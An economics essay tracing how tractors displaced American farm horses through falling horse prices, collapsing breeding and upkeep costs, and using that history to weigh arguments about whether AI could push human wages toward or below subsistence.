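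A mature farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. Between 1880 and 1920, horses and mules on farms ate the crops from roughly 22 percent of harvested U.S. cropland, and those in cities and mines another 5 percent. The farm animals also grazed about 80 million acres of pasture. They had to be fed whether or not they worked. On most of the Iowa farms, a horse cost between $60 and $110 a year to keep, typically about $90, and feed made up about three-quarters of the cost.

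Horses also took up a lot of their owners' time. USDA estimated that farmers spent 792 million hours looking after them in 1944. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, counts 12.6 million animals that year, so each took about 63 hours, or more than a week and a half of full-time work. Present-day market gardeners who use horses spend more, an average of 136 hours per horse according to a survey in *Rural Heritage*, but they keep the animals stabled for much of the day to collect the manure.

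Horses live for many years, so when lorries and tractors took over their work, a surplus remained even if breeders stopped producing more. With more horses for sale and fewer buyers, prices fell. After allowing for inflation, a mature horse in 1925 was worth less than half as much as one in 1915, a drop that nearly matched the fall in tractor prices. USDA statisticians had trouble collecting horse prices for the department's 1925 bulletin, and blamed motor vehicles for the deterioration of the market.

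Feed then became cheaper as well. Land that had grown oats and hay for horses could grow food for people or cattle, and tractors helped farmers produce more on the rest. The extra output pushed down the price of crops, including those that horses ate. If feed prices halved, the typical Iowa horse would cost about $56 a year to keep instead of $90. The remaining costs, such as the farmer's time, did not depend on feed prices. Each farmer who bought a tractor therefore made it slightly cheaper for others to keep using horses.

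In earlier research, economic historians repeatedly compared the cost of farming with horses and with tractors and found little difference, which seemed to suggest that the tractor had no great advantage. Olmstead and Rhode reply that horse and feed prices had fallen far enough to keep horses competitive for the time being. The small gap reflected how well the market for horses worked and was a poor guide to their future.

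The effect was strongest in the South. In 1925 only 1.3 percent of farms in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi had a tractor, but horse prices there had already halved since 1920. Prices fell because the South bought its animals in a national market that was filling with horses from northern farms and cities. California dealers for the tractor maker Caterpillar took horses in part exchange and shipped them to the South to keep them off the local market. Southern farmers therefore had unusually cheap animals just as companies were introducing the first tractors that could cultivate cotton. Many also had farms too small for a full-sized machine. In 1934 International Harvester introduced a smaller general-purpose model that could replace the single horse or mule on such a farm, and White credits it with starting the tractor's spread in the region.

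The Depression slowed the switch from horses to tractors, because tractor prices fell by less than other prices between 1929 and 1933. During the Second World War, the American government limited how many tractors manufacturers could build.

### Dobbin's q

Low prices kept existing horses at work but gave breeders little reason to produce more. Breeding was a specialised business. In 1920, 73 percent of American farms had horses, but only 1.5 percent had a stallion. Anyone who bred a mare had to feed the colt for about three years before it could do a full day's work, and lost money if it then sold for less than it had cost to raise.

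Olmstead and Rhode express this as a ratio:

*q* = price of a mature horse ÷ cost of rearing a colt to maturity

"Tobin's q", named after the economist James Tobin, is the market price of an asset divided by the cost of producing a new one. "Dobbin's q" is the same ratio for horses, after a traditional name for a farm horse. If rearing a horse costs $100 and a grown one sells for $120, *q* is 1.2 and breeding is profitable. If a grown horse sells for $80, *q* is 0.8, and a farmer who needs a horse does better to buy a grown one than to rear one.

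The estimates of rearing costs start from a 1912 government survey that asked correspondents across the country what it cost to raise a horse from birth to the age of three. Two methods projected these costs to other years. One used differences between places in the survey to work out how costs depend on the prices of feed, labour and other inputs. The other gave each input a fixed weight and followed its price over time. The analysis then compared yearly changes in *q* with yearly changes in the breeding rate (colts under a year old as a share of all horses and mules) from 1914 to 1960. It included the changes in *q* over the previous three years because breeders need time to respond.

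A lasting fall of 10 percent in *q* was associated with a fall of 6.8 to 9.2 percent in the breeding rate, depending on the cost series. Prices may not explain all of this fall. Breeders who expected tractors to replace horses would have bred fewer horses whatever the price that year, and the same expectation would have led buyers to offer less. Either way, breeders reacted quickly to the prospect of lower demand.

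The number of licensed stallions and jacks (male donkeys used to breed mules) also fell. In six important breeding states it peaked around 1915, and by the mid-1920s it was typically less than a third of what it had been a decade earlier. In the mid-1920s USDA was already predicting a shortage of work animals, and Time reported that the department was advising farmers to breed more mares. Farmers mostly ignored the advice, and they were right to. By 1931 USDA was warning that breeders were producing only half of the million horse colts and 300,000 mule colts needed each year to maintain the population. Breeding recovered a little in the 1930s, when horse prices rose relative to costs, but not nearly enough to reverse the decline.

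With so few colts, the average age of horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12½ in 1935. By the mid-1920s animals accounted for only 15 to 30 percent of the pulling power that farmers added each year, although they still supplied 60 percent of all farm power in 1930. Most spending on pulling power had shifted to tractors when nearly nine in ten farms still didn't own one.

### What became of the animals

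Most farm horses seem to have grown old on farms. In 1940 the number of horses and mules on American farms fell by 314,000, and federally inspected plants slaughtered 18,700, equal to 6 percent of the decline. Olmstead and Rhode think many farmers kept their old animals out of attachment, even after buying a tractor, and that this must have slowed the replacement of horses by tractors.

The 6 percent figure comes from Csorba's report, which calculates the number of horses that "disappeared" each year by subtracting that year's population from the previous year's. Births during the year offset some of the deaths in this calculation, so the share of dying horses that went to these plants was even lower than 6 percent. But the figure leaves out any horses that other slaughterhouses killed.

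Sentiment protected horses from slaughter only for a while. The share rose to 28 percent in 1947 and 49 percent in 1956, and most of the meat went into dog and cat food. Csorba's yearly figures from 1940 to 1958 add up to about 3.4 million slaughtered animals, compared with a total decline of 11.4 million.

Slaughter was heavier in Britain. Jane Badger Books cites a 1952 report by the Blue Cross, an animal charity, that 719,500 farm horses had gone to slaughter since 1939 and that the country had lost about 1.5 million horses in fourteen years. Railway horses had more public support because people met them in the street and fed them. In Northampton, a local businessman and two animal charities raised £540 in under three weeks to buy the station's nine horses and send them to a farm. British railways still had 9,077 horses in 1945, a third of the number in 1913, and retired the last one in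 1967.

By the mid-1950s the horses and mules left on American farms did very little work. About a third of farms used one for at least a day's work in 1956, and two-thirds of those used them for fewer than ten days. Horses still pulled the planters on 12 percent of machine-planted corn and cotton acreage, but a horse-drawn planter covered an average of 16 acres a year, compared with 70 for a tractor-drawn one. By 1958 the south-eastern states had 38 percent of the country's horses and mules, up from 17 percent in 1920. Labour was relatively cheap there, and a farmer with a few acres of tobacco or cotton could not afford a tractor and its implements.

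Numbers have since partly recovered. A government survey counted 5.3 million horses and other equines in the United States at the start of 1999, including 3.2 million on farms, more than farms had in 1960. Owners kept almost all of them for recreation rather than work. Estimates vary with the method, and Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry* cites one of 9.2 million for 2003. Even that is about a third of the number in 1910, when the country had far fewer people.

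### How sudden was it?

Andy Jones argues in a December 2025 essay that steam and petrol engines improved steadily for two centuries, with little effect on horses for most of that time, and that 90 percent of American horses then disappeared between 1930 and 1950. In his account, engines became as good as horses suddenly, despite this gradual progress. He suggests that people may have a similar experience.

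Jones's dates and percentage do not fit the census. The number of horses and mules on farms fell 60 percent between 1930 and 1950, from 18.9 million to 7.6 million. It took about four decades to fall by nearly 90 percent, from 25.2 million in 1920 to 3.0 million in 1959. Including town horses makes little difference, because most of them had gone before 1930. They were the only large group whose numbers fell about as fast as Jones describes, but their decline ended before the one he describes began.

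Farm horses also disappeared gradually. Farms lost 6.3 million animals in the 1920s, 5.0 million in the 1930s, 6.3 million in the 1940s and 4.7 million from 1950 to 1959, a nearly linear decline. But the share of remaining animals lost rose from about 25 percent in each of the first two decades to 45 percent in the 1940s and 61 percent in the 1950s.

Jones's argument works better for particular places. Illinois, in the middle of the Corn Belt, lost 78 percent of its horses and mules between 1930 and 1950. Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi together lost only 24 percent over the same period, then 63 percent in the next nine years. Tractors supplied 31 percent of those four states' farm pulling power in 1940 and 72 percent in 1950. Small Farmer's Journal's *Book Review Mule South to Tractor South* says no one foresaw how fast the Deep South would change, although the Midwest had already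 gone through a similar change. The national decline looks smooth partly because it combines many local declines that began at different times.

The part of Jones's claim about steady engine progress is harder to defend. Between 1925 and 1940, as in the age of steam, efficiency mattered less than the number of farm jobs an engine could do. That number depended on particular inventions, one of which International Harvester had nearly abandoned.

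Breeding, however, changed quickly. Within about ten years of 1915, most stallion owners in the main breeding states had left the business, while horses were still common in the fields. The number of colts was therefore a much earlier indicator of the horse's decline than the number of horses at work. If there is a human counterpart, it is probably whether employers still hire and train beginners, since a firm can stop doing that long before it dismisses anyone.

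### An asset with an owner

Breeding could fall so quickly because a horse was a capital good, a long-lasting productive asset like a plough or a barn. Its owner decided whether to work it, sell it, retire it or send it to slaughter, and whether to raise another in its place. Olmstead and Rhode compare the cost studies of horses and tractors with the debate over whether American slavery was profitable. They argue that in both cases such comparisons mainly show whether the market for a long-lived asset was working properly, as the horse market apparently was. Prices fell, breeders stopped breeding, and within about forty years the number of farm horses had shrunk to match the little work left for them.

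Nobody owns free workers, and people don't raise children only when the children's expected wages will cover the cost. So if demand for some kinds of human work fell as demand for horses did, the number of people would not shrink to match it. People would still need an income, and the fall in demand would lead to lower pay or unemployment.

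## Comparative advantage and the cost of upkeep

The usual reply to the analogy with horses is that, however good machines become, people will still have a comparative advantage in whatever they are relatively least bad at. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, write that this principle "strongly suggests" that most workers will have useful tasks even in a much more automated economy. They call it "nonsensical" to expect machines to have both an absolute and a comparative advantage in every activity. This is true of comparative advantage by definition, because a machine that is relatively better at some tasks has to be relatively worse at others. But a machine could still have an absolute advantage in every task, since that only requires it to do each one better than people do.

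The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) wrote *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in response to engineers and investors who were sure that AI would put many people out of work. He accepts that AI may one day do everything better than people, but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs, many of them similar to today's. A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from deals. AI is similarly limited by computing power, which people do not need. If there is never enough computing power for every use, its owners will save it for the most valuable uses and leave the rest to people.

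Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, adds that prices adjust. As AI improves, employers want more computing power and less labour, so wages fall relative to the cost of computing until people are again the cheaper choice for some tasks. Cheaper labour also encourages people to invent labour-intensive tasks. Hendrickson thinks this is enough to reject the idea that machines will do everything, but grants that comparative advantage is "hardly something to hang one's hat on" if everyone who works lives at subsistence.

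### A horse and a tractor

Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both jobs. But ploughing an acre with the tractor means forgoing 10 ton-miles of hauling, while ploughing it with the horse means forgoing only 5, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer who owns one of each should plough with the horse, which frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles.

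This leaves out the cost of keeping the horse. Suppose farmers can rent any number of tractors at *r* dollars a day. A tractor then ploughs an acre for *r*/5, so nobody will pay more than that for a day of the horse's ploughing, which also covers one acre. A day of its hauling is worth at most *r*/10. At a rent of $10, the horse's day is worth up to $2.00, and an owner who spends $1.50 a day on upkeep will keep it. If the rent falls to $6, the horse's day is worth at most $1.20, and the owner loses at least 30 cents a day by keeping it. The horse's comparative advantage in ploughing has not changed, because it still gives up half as much hauling per acre as the tractor does.

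The same reasoning gives a ceiling on what any worker can earn in competition with machines:

highest possible pay = *r* × the largest value, across all tasks, of (worker's output ÷ machine's output)

Hendrickson uses the same relationship to argue that people will keep some tasks. On this argument, people should do task *j* whenever *w*/*L*(*j*) < *c*/*A*(*j*), where *w* is the wage, *c* is the cost of a unit of computing power, and *L*(*j*) and *A*(*j*) are what a worker and a unit of computing power can produce. Multiplying both sides by *L*(*j*) gives *w* < *c* × *L*(*j*)/*A*(*j*), which is the pay ceiling for that task. Some wage is always low enough to satisfy this condition, just as, in Clark's account, there was always a wage at which every horse could have kept its job.

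Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives the same limit for an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically useful work. In the long run, nobody earns more than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them in whichever of their tasks is hardest to automate. Restrepo also points out that comparative advantage does not require each side to specialise completely, as is often assumed. A large enough trading partner produces both goods and sets their relative price. When tractors are plentiful, they haul and do most of the ploughing, so the horse's owner has to accept the tractor's price per acre.

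Because the ceiling depends on the worker's best task, a single task that machines cannot do removes it. Pay for that task then depends on how much people want it done and how many others can do it. Corn farmers' horses stayed in work for this reason, since early tractors could not cultivate growing corn. Some improvements in machines also leave the ceiling unchanged. If an improved tractor hauled 500 ton-miles a day instead of 50 and still rented for $10, the horse's comparative advantage in ploughing would be much larger, but a day of its work would still be worth at most $2.00. The horse would gain only if better hauling increased demand for tractors enough to raise their rent.

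### How scarce machines would have to be

Smith's optimism depends on something like that rise in rent. In one of Smith's examples, a unit of computing power produces $1,000 of value in an hour as an AI doctor, while a human doctor produces $200. The same unit could produce $2,000 as an AI electrical engineer. Nobody will use it to produce $1,000 when it could produce $2,000, so the human doctor sees the patient.

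The result depends on the $2,000 figure. Suppose chips become so plentiful that the best use left for another unit of computing power is worth only $500. The human doctor, who produces a fifth as much as that unit, can then earn at most $100 an hour. Smith replies that more AI makes society richer, richer people demand more AI, and the opportunity cost of using AI therefore rises without limit. But total demand can rise while the value of one more unit stays the same or falls. In Restrepo's model, the economy grows as long as computing power does, but the price of a unit of computing power levels off and wages stop growing too.

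Recent prices suggest how quickly the ceiling could fall. *Economic impact of AI*, a collection of work by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023 on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. If the cost of using AI for a task fell at the same rate, a pay ceiling of $200 a day would drop to about $15 within a year. This fall would apply only to tasks AI can already do at the given level, so someone who could also clean hotel rooms could still do that instead.

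The supply of machines looks more limited. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once if they were based on the most advanced models. That is few compared with a world workforce of more than 3 billion people, even if each agent works around the clock. But the same memory could run billions of agents based on efficient open models, so the most advanced models could stay scarce while good-enough substitutes became common. Smith cites Rock's law, which says that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as evidence that computing power also has bottlenecks. These bottlenecks slow the growth in the number of machines, but nobody knows whether they can keep human pay high as chips improve.

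In 2026 Smith reposted the essay and clarified its claim, which was only that good jobs are possible if something limits AI without also limiting people. Many readers had taken it as a promise of good jobs no matter how good AI gets. Smith now suggests that governments may have to provide such a limit, with laws that stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy people need.

### Why cheaper goods can protect workers

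In the horse example, the rent of tractors fell while the cost of living stayed at $1.50. The example is a poor model of people in this respect, because if machines do all the work, they should make goods cheaper as well. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety*, which discusses Mokyr and colleagues' paper in terms of "Peak Horse" and "Peak Human", describes this as a hope that machines will cut the price of goods faster than the value of the median worker's labour. Under some conditions, cheaper goods do protect workers.

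Suppose a smallholder takes the horse's place. The smallholder can also plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles a day, and needs half an acre of ploughing and 2 ton-miles of hauling to live for a day. Working alone, the smallholder would spend half the day ploughing and two-fifths of it hauling, with a tenth to spare. Once tractors can be rented for $10 a day, ploughing costs $2.00 an acre and hauling costs 20 cents a ton-mile, so a day's needs cost $1.40. The smallholder can earn $2.00 by ploughing all day for other people. Needs cost 70 percent of pay at any rent. If the rent falls to $6, for example, pay drops to $1.20 and the cost of a day's needs drops to 84 cents.

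This result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. In a competitive market people choose their best-paid task, so a day's pay is at least the market price of anything they could have made in that time. Buying a thing therefore never takes more working time than making it. If machines can make everything people need, and people can still work as they did before, their pay always buys at least what they could have produced alone.

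That guarantee is weak for most people in rich countries, who could produce very little alone. Restrepo has a stronger version for workers as a group. If a representative slice of the workforce moved to a zone without AGI and went back to producing as before, their total earnings would be the same as they were before AGI. A competitive economy already arranges production in the most valuable way, so moving these workers cannot raise total output, and they must be producing at least as much where they are. Total wages in the AGI economy therefore cannot be lower than total wages before it. But this result covers only the total, so some workers could lose while others gained more.

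Both arguments assume that people can go on working as before, which takes land, energy and tools. Suppose the smallholder is a tenant and pays 40 cents a day in rent for land, which tractors do not make cheaper. With tractors at $10, living costs $1.80 a day and pay is $2.00. With tractors at $6, living costs $1.24 and pay is $1.20, so the smallholder can no longer live by working. An owner of the same plot would pay no rent and could still live on $1.20 a day.

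Restrepo acknowledges that a zone without AGI would have to compete with the rest of the economy for scarce resources. He thinks the danger is limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, total income from wages and land would still rise, and people own the land as well as their labour. This argument is reasonable for a population as a whole, but it does not help tenants, who include most people with few marketable skills.

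Workers can lose access to tools in much the same way. The economist Philip Trammell describes an economy in which owners can use their capital with or without workers. If the capital that runs without workers improves quickly enough, owners shift nearly all their capital to that use. They leave workers only the most necessary tools, and wages fall toward zero even though land is not scarce. For example, when a warehouse owner rebuilds the aisles for robots, human pickers lose their workplace as well as their jobs.

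Wages can fall below subsistence either when machines do not lower the price of something people need to live, or when people lose the land and tools that made their work productive.

### Why cheaper feed did not save the horse

Horses were in both situations. Tractors made feed cheaper, so upkeep fell along with the value of a horse's work. Horses still lost because feed was only about three-quarters of the cost of upkeep, so upkeep fell less than the value of their work. In the table, upkeep of $1.50 is $1.10 for feed and 40 cents for the stable, the vet and the owner's time. The last column assumes that feed prices fall in proportion to the rent of a tractor, which favours the horse.

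| Tractor rent per day | Most a horse's day is worth | Upkeep if feed stays at $1.10 | Upkeep if feed gets cheaper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 | $2.00 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| $6 | $1.20 | $1.50 | $1.06 |
| $4 | $0.80 | $1.50 | $0.84 |

With cheaper feed, the horse is worth keeping at a rent of $6 after all, and its owner gives it up only when the rent falls below about $4.44. Cheap feed also delayed the switch to tractors on American farms. Farmers eventually switched because tractors did not reduce the other 40 cents, which covered the stable and the owner's time.

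Smith explains the horse's fate in similar terms, arguing that people could make more profitable use of the urban land taken up by stables and the time spent caring for horses. Urban land mattered less for farm horses, which were the great majority, but the argument about care applies to them too. A horse also could not fall back on working for itself, because it owned no pasture and needed a person to drive it.

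Workers also have upkeep costs, like the horse's 40 cents. Their food and clothes may get cheaper while rent near the job does not. Care for a child or a sick parent takes another person's time. Machines might reduce the cost of building and of some kinds of care, but they cannot make more land in the middle of a city.

### When horses replaced men

The first economists to work through this problem worried that horses would take work from people. David Ricardo had believed that machinery benefited everyone, apart from some inconvenience while capital and workers moved between trades. In the chapter "On Machinery" in the 1821 edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, he wrote that he now thought machinery was "often very injurious" to workers.

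His example is a capitalist who spends £13,000 a year on wages. The workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, which leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist has half of them build a machine instead. By the end of that year the workers have produced a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 worth of necessities. The capitalist consumes £2,000 of these necessities as usual and has £5,500 left to pay wages, 58 percent less than before. From then on the machine and the remaining workers have to produce only £7,500 a year to maintain the same profit. The capitalist is no worse off, but the country produces half as much and can support fewer workers.

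Near the end of the chapter, Ricardo considers a farmer who employs a hundred men and finds that he would get a greater return by feeding horses the food that supports fifty of the men. He makes the change, and some of the men become redundant unless his income grows enough to employ them as well as the horses. Total output can rise here while workers lose, because the horses eat what the men used to eat.

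Mokyr and colleagues describe Ricardo as "terribly wrong" about how machinery would reduce the overall demand for labour. Ricardo's claim was more cautious. He wanted to prove that machinery *may* reduce output and harm workers, and said he had assumed a sudden invention only to make the principle clear. In practice, he wrote, inventions came gradually, and the savings from them would create new demand for labour. He expected this demand to keep growing with capital, but more slowly. He also opposed discouraging machines, because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home.

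Nine years later Nassau Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages*, dismissed Ricardo's main example. He did not believe there was any recorded case of lifeless machines reducing a country's total output, and British cotton mills were using 190 million pounds of cotton a year, compared with less than 100,000 before the spinning jenny. But he accepted the case of horses, which he called "animated machines". Suppose twenty farm workers produce food for themselves and for six servants of the farmer. Five horses, which eat as much as eight men, can do the work of ten. The farm still produces food for 26, but the horses leave enough for only 18 people. Ten of them work on the farm and eight serve the farmer, so he has gained two servants and eight people have lost their living.

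Senior thought this was happening in Ireland at the time and caused much of the distress there. Landowners were combining small plots into large farms that brought in more rent. In his example, 500 acres that had fed fifty families became one farm that was worked by ten families and ten horses and fed thirty families. He expected better farming to make up the loss soon. The people who left the plots had lost both their work and the land they could have used to feed themselves, so they did not have the protection that cheaper goods offer.

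Smith gives later examples of markets moving an essential resource to whoever can pay more. Large farms take most of the water in the Colorado River, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. Historians also think that cash crops worsened a famine that killed millions of people in India in the late nineteenth century. The resource would be energy in the case of AI. If AI's owners can profitably turn more energy into more AI, they could bid up the price of fuel and food until ordinary people cannot afford them. Smith expects most governments to prevent this.

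### Barnett's forecast

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for Epoch AI, puts numbers on the danger. Barnett guesses that there is roughly a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. The argument starts from a standard equation for total output:

*Y* = *A* *L*ᵃ *K*ᵇ *W*ᶜ, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1

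Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *W* is land or any other resource that investment cannot increase. The wage is the extra output from one more worker. If AGI can replace people in every job, each AI worker adds to *L*, which lowers the wage if capital and land stay the same.

How far the wage falls depends on what else grows. For example, if *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.3, *c* = 0.1 and the wage starts at $100 a day, it falls to about $6 when AI increases the labour supply a thousandfold and nothing else changes. If capital also increases a thousandfold, the wage falls only to about $50, and doubling *A* brings it back to $100. A crash within 20 years therefore requires AI workers to multiply much faster than the things they work with. Barnett thinks this is plausible because the world's computing power doubles every few years, while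 doubling the American railway network would be an enormous project. But AI could also speed up construction and research, and Barnett thinks wages might keep rising for many years.

The long-run forecast relies on technology having limits. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. At some point progress must slow, and after that a growing number of AI workers will share the available land and energy. In an economy without AI, if human workers earned less than subsistence, their numbers would shrink until wages recovered. With AI, wages can stay below human subsistence, because AI workers can keep multiplying as long as their pay covers their electricity.

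This shows that growth cannot continue forever, but not that it will stop within a century. The 2 in 3 estimate depends on AI bringing the world close to its physical limits very quickly, and Barnett offers it as a guess. Trammell agrees that perfect substitutes for labour, combined with a scarce resource, would lower wages. But natural resources earn only a small share of income today, so Trammell considers this effect weak in an economy not too different from the present one. Food is more worrying than the average good because growing it takes a lot of land.

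Low wages don't have to mean poverty. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make most people much richer through investments, property and government payments, even if wages collapse. They concede that people who own almost nothing could be in danger, but think the risk is small for citizens of rich democracies. Their essay is on the website of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work as soon as possible, so they have an interest in reaching an optimistic conclusion.

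### Can people use the machines?

In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) replies to Barnett and others that people differ from horses in ways that should keep human pay up. One difference is that engines were almost perfect substitutes for horses, while AI is not a perfect substitute for people. Two inputs are perfect substitutes only if one replaces the other at the same rate in every task, so an AI that can do the work of a thousand programmers but only two economists is an imperfect substitute. Even people with and without degrees are imperfect substitutes for each other, according to labour market studies.

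The history of farm horses does not fit this well. Tabarrok suggests that engines were about 100 times better than horses at everything, but early tractors could not cultivate corn at all. The tractor in the example above is an imperfect substitute, since it is five times as good as the horse at one job and ten times as good at the other, but it still replaces the horse when the rent falls to $6. Tabarrok concedes that imperfect substitution does not guarantee good pay, because the value of what people make could fall by more than their productivity rises.

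His stronger argument is that people can use new technology. Food prices have fallen sharply over the past two centuries, but farmers still earn a good living because each produces so much more. Horses cannot drive tractors, and although mowers and reapers made them more useful, after about 1925 engineers designed farm machinery mainly for tractors.

A tool that doubles a worker's output also doubles the ceiling on their pay, unless the competing machine can use the tool too. Tractors could pull everything horses pulled, and AI that can operate any software or robot would gain as much from most new tools as people do. Tabarrok imagines people moving up to run research laboratories or companies staffed by AI. That may work for people who already manage others, but it is harder to imagine for someone who washes dishes, unless running a company becomes much easier.

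Tabarrok also expects people, as the owners of AI, to spend much of their new income on things that other people make, such as restaurant service, health care and handmade luxuries, whereas the income from mechanised farming mostly went to goods that horses could not produce. Tabarrok writes that this prediction could fail if robots with roughly human intelligence were cheap enough to take many jobs without making society much richer, or if people spent most of their lives and money in virtual worlds full of status goods that only AI can make. The robots would be the greater threat to workers with few marketable skills, because much of their work is physical.

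### Workers whom nobody hires

The pay ceiling leaves out the other costs of employing a person that Greenspun listed, so an employer may turn down someone whose work is worth more than their pay. Suppose a kitchen hand's work is worth $70 a day. Supervision, insurance and payroll taxes cost the restaurant $15 a day, and a 1 percent daily chance of a $1,000 mistake adds an average of $10. That leaves at most $45 for pay. If the legal minimum comes to $60 a day, the restaurant will not hire the kitchen hand, even though the work is useful and the kitchen hand may have a comparative advantage in it.

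A lower minimum wage would allow the restaurant to make an offer, but $45 a day would not cover rent, food and fares of $70. The cost of living therefore sets a floor under wages that governments cannot remove by repealing a law. People with savings or family support can accept less, and others may have to if the alternative is no income, but they cannot do so for long.

The economist Tyler Cowen went further after the 2008 recession and suggested that some of the unemployed were "zero marginal product" workers, meaning that hiring them would add nothing to a firm's output. American output had recovered faster than employment, so firms were apparently managing without many of the people they had dismissed. Critics answered that a slump makes good workers look useless, just as a waiter who adds a great deal in a full restaurant adds nothing in an empty one.

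The later fall in unemployment supports the critics, since most of those who wanted work eventually found it. It is weaker evidence about people who stopped looking, because the unemployment rate excludes them. Very few people are unable to do any useful work. It is more common for someone's work to be worth less than the cost of supervising them and correcting their mistakes, which also leaves an employer with no financial reason to hire them.

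Machines have costs of this kind too. Lashkari, Li and colleagues point out in *AI, scale and task-based theories of automation* that a firm often has to train or adapt an AI system for each task before using it. This costs about the same whether the system will do the task ten times a day or ten thousand. They model the automation of visual tasks, such as inspecting products, and project that by 2035 it will reach 23 percent of American firms, which employ 60 percent of workers. A small bakery may therefore keep paying someone to check its loaves for years after a large one has automated the task.

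## Economic models in which machines can do all work

In the example of the horse and the tractor, the tractor's rent was taken as given. In a whole economy, the rent depends on how many machines people build, which depends on how much they save, which depends partly on their wages. Economists have built models that work out rent, machine-building, saving and wages together. Their predictions about wages differ mainly because they make different assumptions about whether some tasks will always need people and how readily savers will supply more machines.

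### New tasks for people

Acemoglu and Restrepo treat production as a long list of tasks. Automation moves tasks from workers to machines, which reduces demand for labour. But the economy also keeps gaining new and more complex tasks, in which people have a comparative advantage. In a simple version of the model, the tasks in use run from *N* − 1 to *N*, machines do those below *I*, and

labour share = *N* − *I*

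Suppose *N* is 1 and *I* is 0.4, so workers receive 60 percent of national income. If automation raises *I* to 0.5, their share falls to 50 percent. If *N* then rises to 1.1, because new tasks replace the oldest tenth of the list, the share returns to 60 percent.

Pay can rise even while the labour share falls. If the automation that cut the share from 60 to 50 percent also raised output by 25 percent, average pay would rise by about 4 percent. If it raised output by only 10 percent, pay would fall by about 8 percent. The worst machines for workers are therefore those that cost only slightly less than the people they replace, because they raise output the least. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell said that widespread job losses with so little growth were possible but unlikely, because technology that can replace so many people would probably also make the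 economy grow fast.

Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that people differ from horses because people can take up new, complex tasks. Horses also took up new jobs in the nineteenth century, such as pulling omnibuses and reapers, which somewhat complicates this distinction. But all of these jobs consisted of pulling, so once engines could pull everywhere horses worked, they replaced horses in the new jobs as well as the old ones.

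In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) make a similar point about people. They break jobs down into "atomistic tasks", which are close to the basic functions of the brain. They argue that, at this level, innovation creates nothing new and only recombines what people could already do. For example, writing prompts for AI systems is a new job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. A machine that can do each of these may be able to do the new job as soon as the job exists. New tasks would then protect workers only while people have some basic ability that machines lack, or while people learn new combinations faster than machines do.

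### When better machines raise average pay

The most reassuring result comes from *Robot arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2019), which finds that new technology is unlikely to lower every worker's pay. It also finds that new technology raises average pay if machines and other investment goods get cheaper relative to consumer goods, as the data suggest they have.

The blog Digitopoly (2019) points out that the economist Herbert Simon had published the core of this argument in 1965, in a book whose first chapter asks what happened to the horses and their jobs. Simon's answer was that the supply of horses shrank along with demand. Labour, by contrast, was the only input that Simon treated as fixed in supply. His equation for a product with a price of 1 is

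*w* × *a* + (1 + *r*) × *b* = 1

Here *w* is the wage, *a* is the labour needed to make the product, *r* is the interest rate and *b* is the capital used up in making it. Competition keeps the price equal to the cost.

Suppose a crate of goods sells for $100 and takes 4 hours of labour and $40 of capital to make. At an interest rate of 5 percent the capital costs $42, which leaves $58 for labour, or $14.50 an hour. A new method needs only 2 hours of labour but $60 of capital. At the old wage a crate made this way costs $92, so firms adopt the method and compete for workers until the cost is back to $100. The capital now costs $63, and the remaining $37 pays for 2 hours at $18.50 each. Workers gain from a machine that does half their work. Savers don't share in the gain because they will supply any amount of capital at 5 percent, so firms don't need to offer them more.

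If the new method made capital scarce and pushed the interest rate up to 20 percent, the capital would cost $72 and workers would get $14.00 an hour, less than before. In a comment under the blog post, the economist Ben Moll wrote that he, Lukasz Rachel and Restrepo had a new project that "breaks" the result in this way, by assuming that savers supply more capital only if they earn a higher return.

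An earlier version, *Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2017), sets out the other assumptions. Doubling all inputs doubles output, firms compete perfectly, and people divide their spending between goods in the same proportions at every income. The model compares economies that have finished adjusting, so it does not describe the years in which workers lose one job and look for another. If building robots required a rare mineral, its owners could take the gains instead of workers. Firms could also take the gains if they used new technology to escape competition.

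Even when all the assumptions hold, the result applies only to average pay. Suppose ten workers each earn $100 a day, and new technology raises the pay of nine of them to $120 while nobody will hire the tenth. Average pay rises to $108, counting the tenth worker's pay as zero. Caselli and Manning accept that most workers could lose, and that there might be no demand for some kinds of workers even at zero pay. They can show only that at least one kind of worker must gain.

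Everyone gains if workers can move freely between occupations, because pay in one occupation then cannot fall far behind pay in the others. Caselli and Manning consider free movement a reasonable approximation over long periods, in which the number of people in each occupation has changed enormously and relative pay much less. The assumption is plausible for young people choosing a career, but much less so for workers with few marketable skills, many of whom are badly paid because they cannot get into better-paid occupations.

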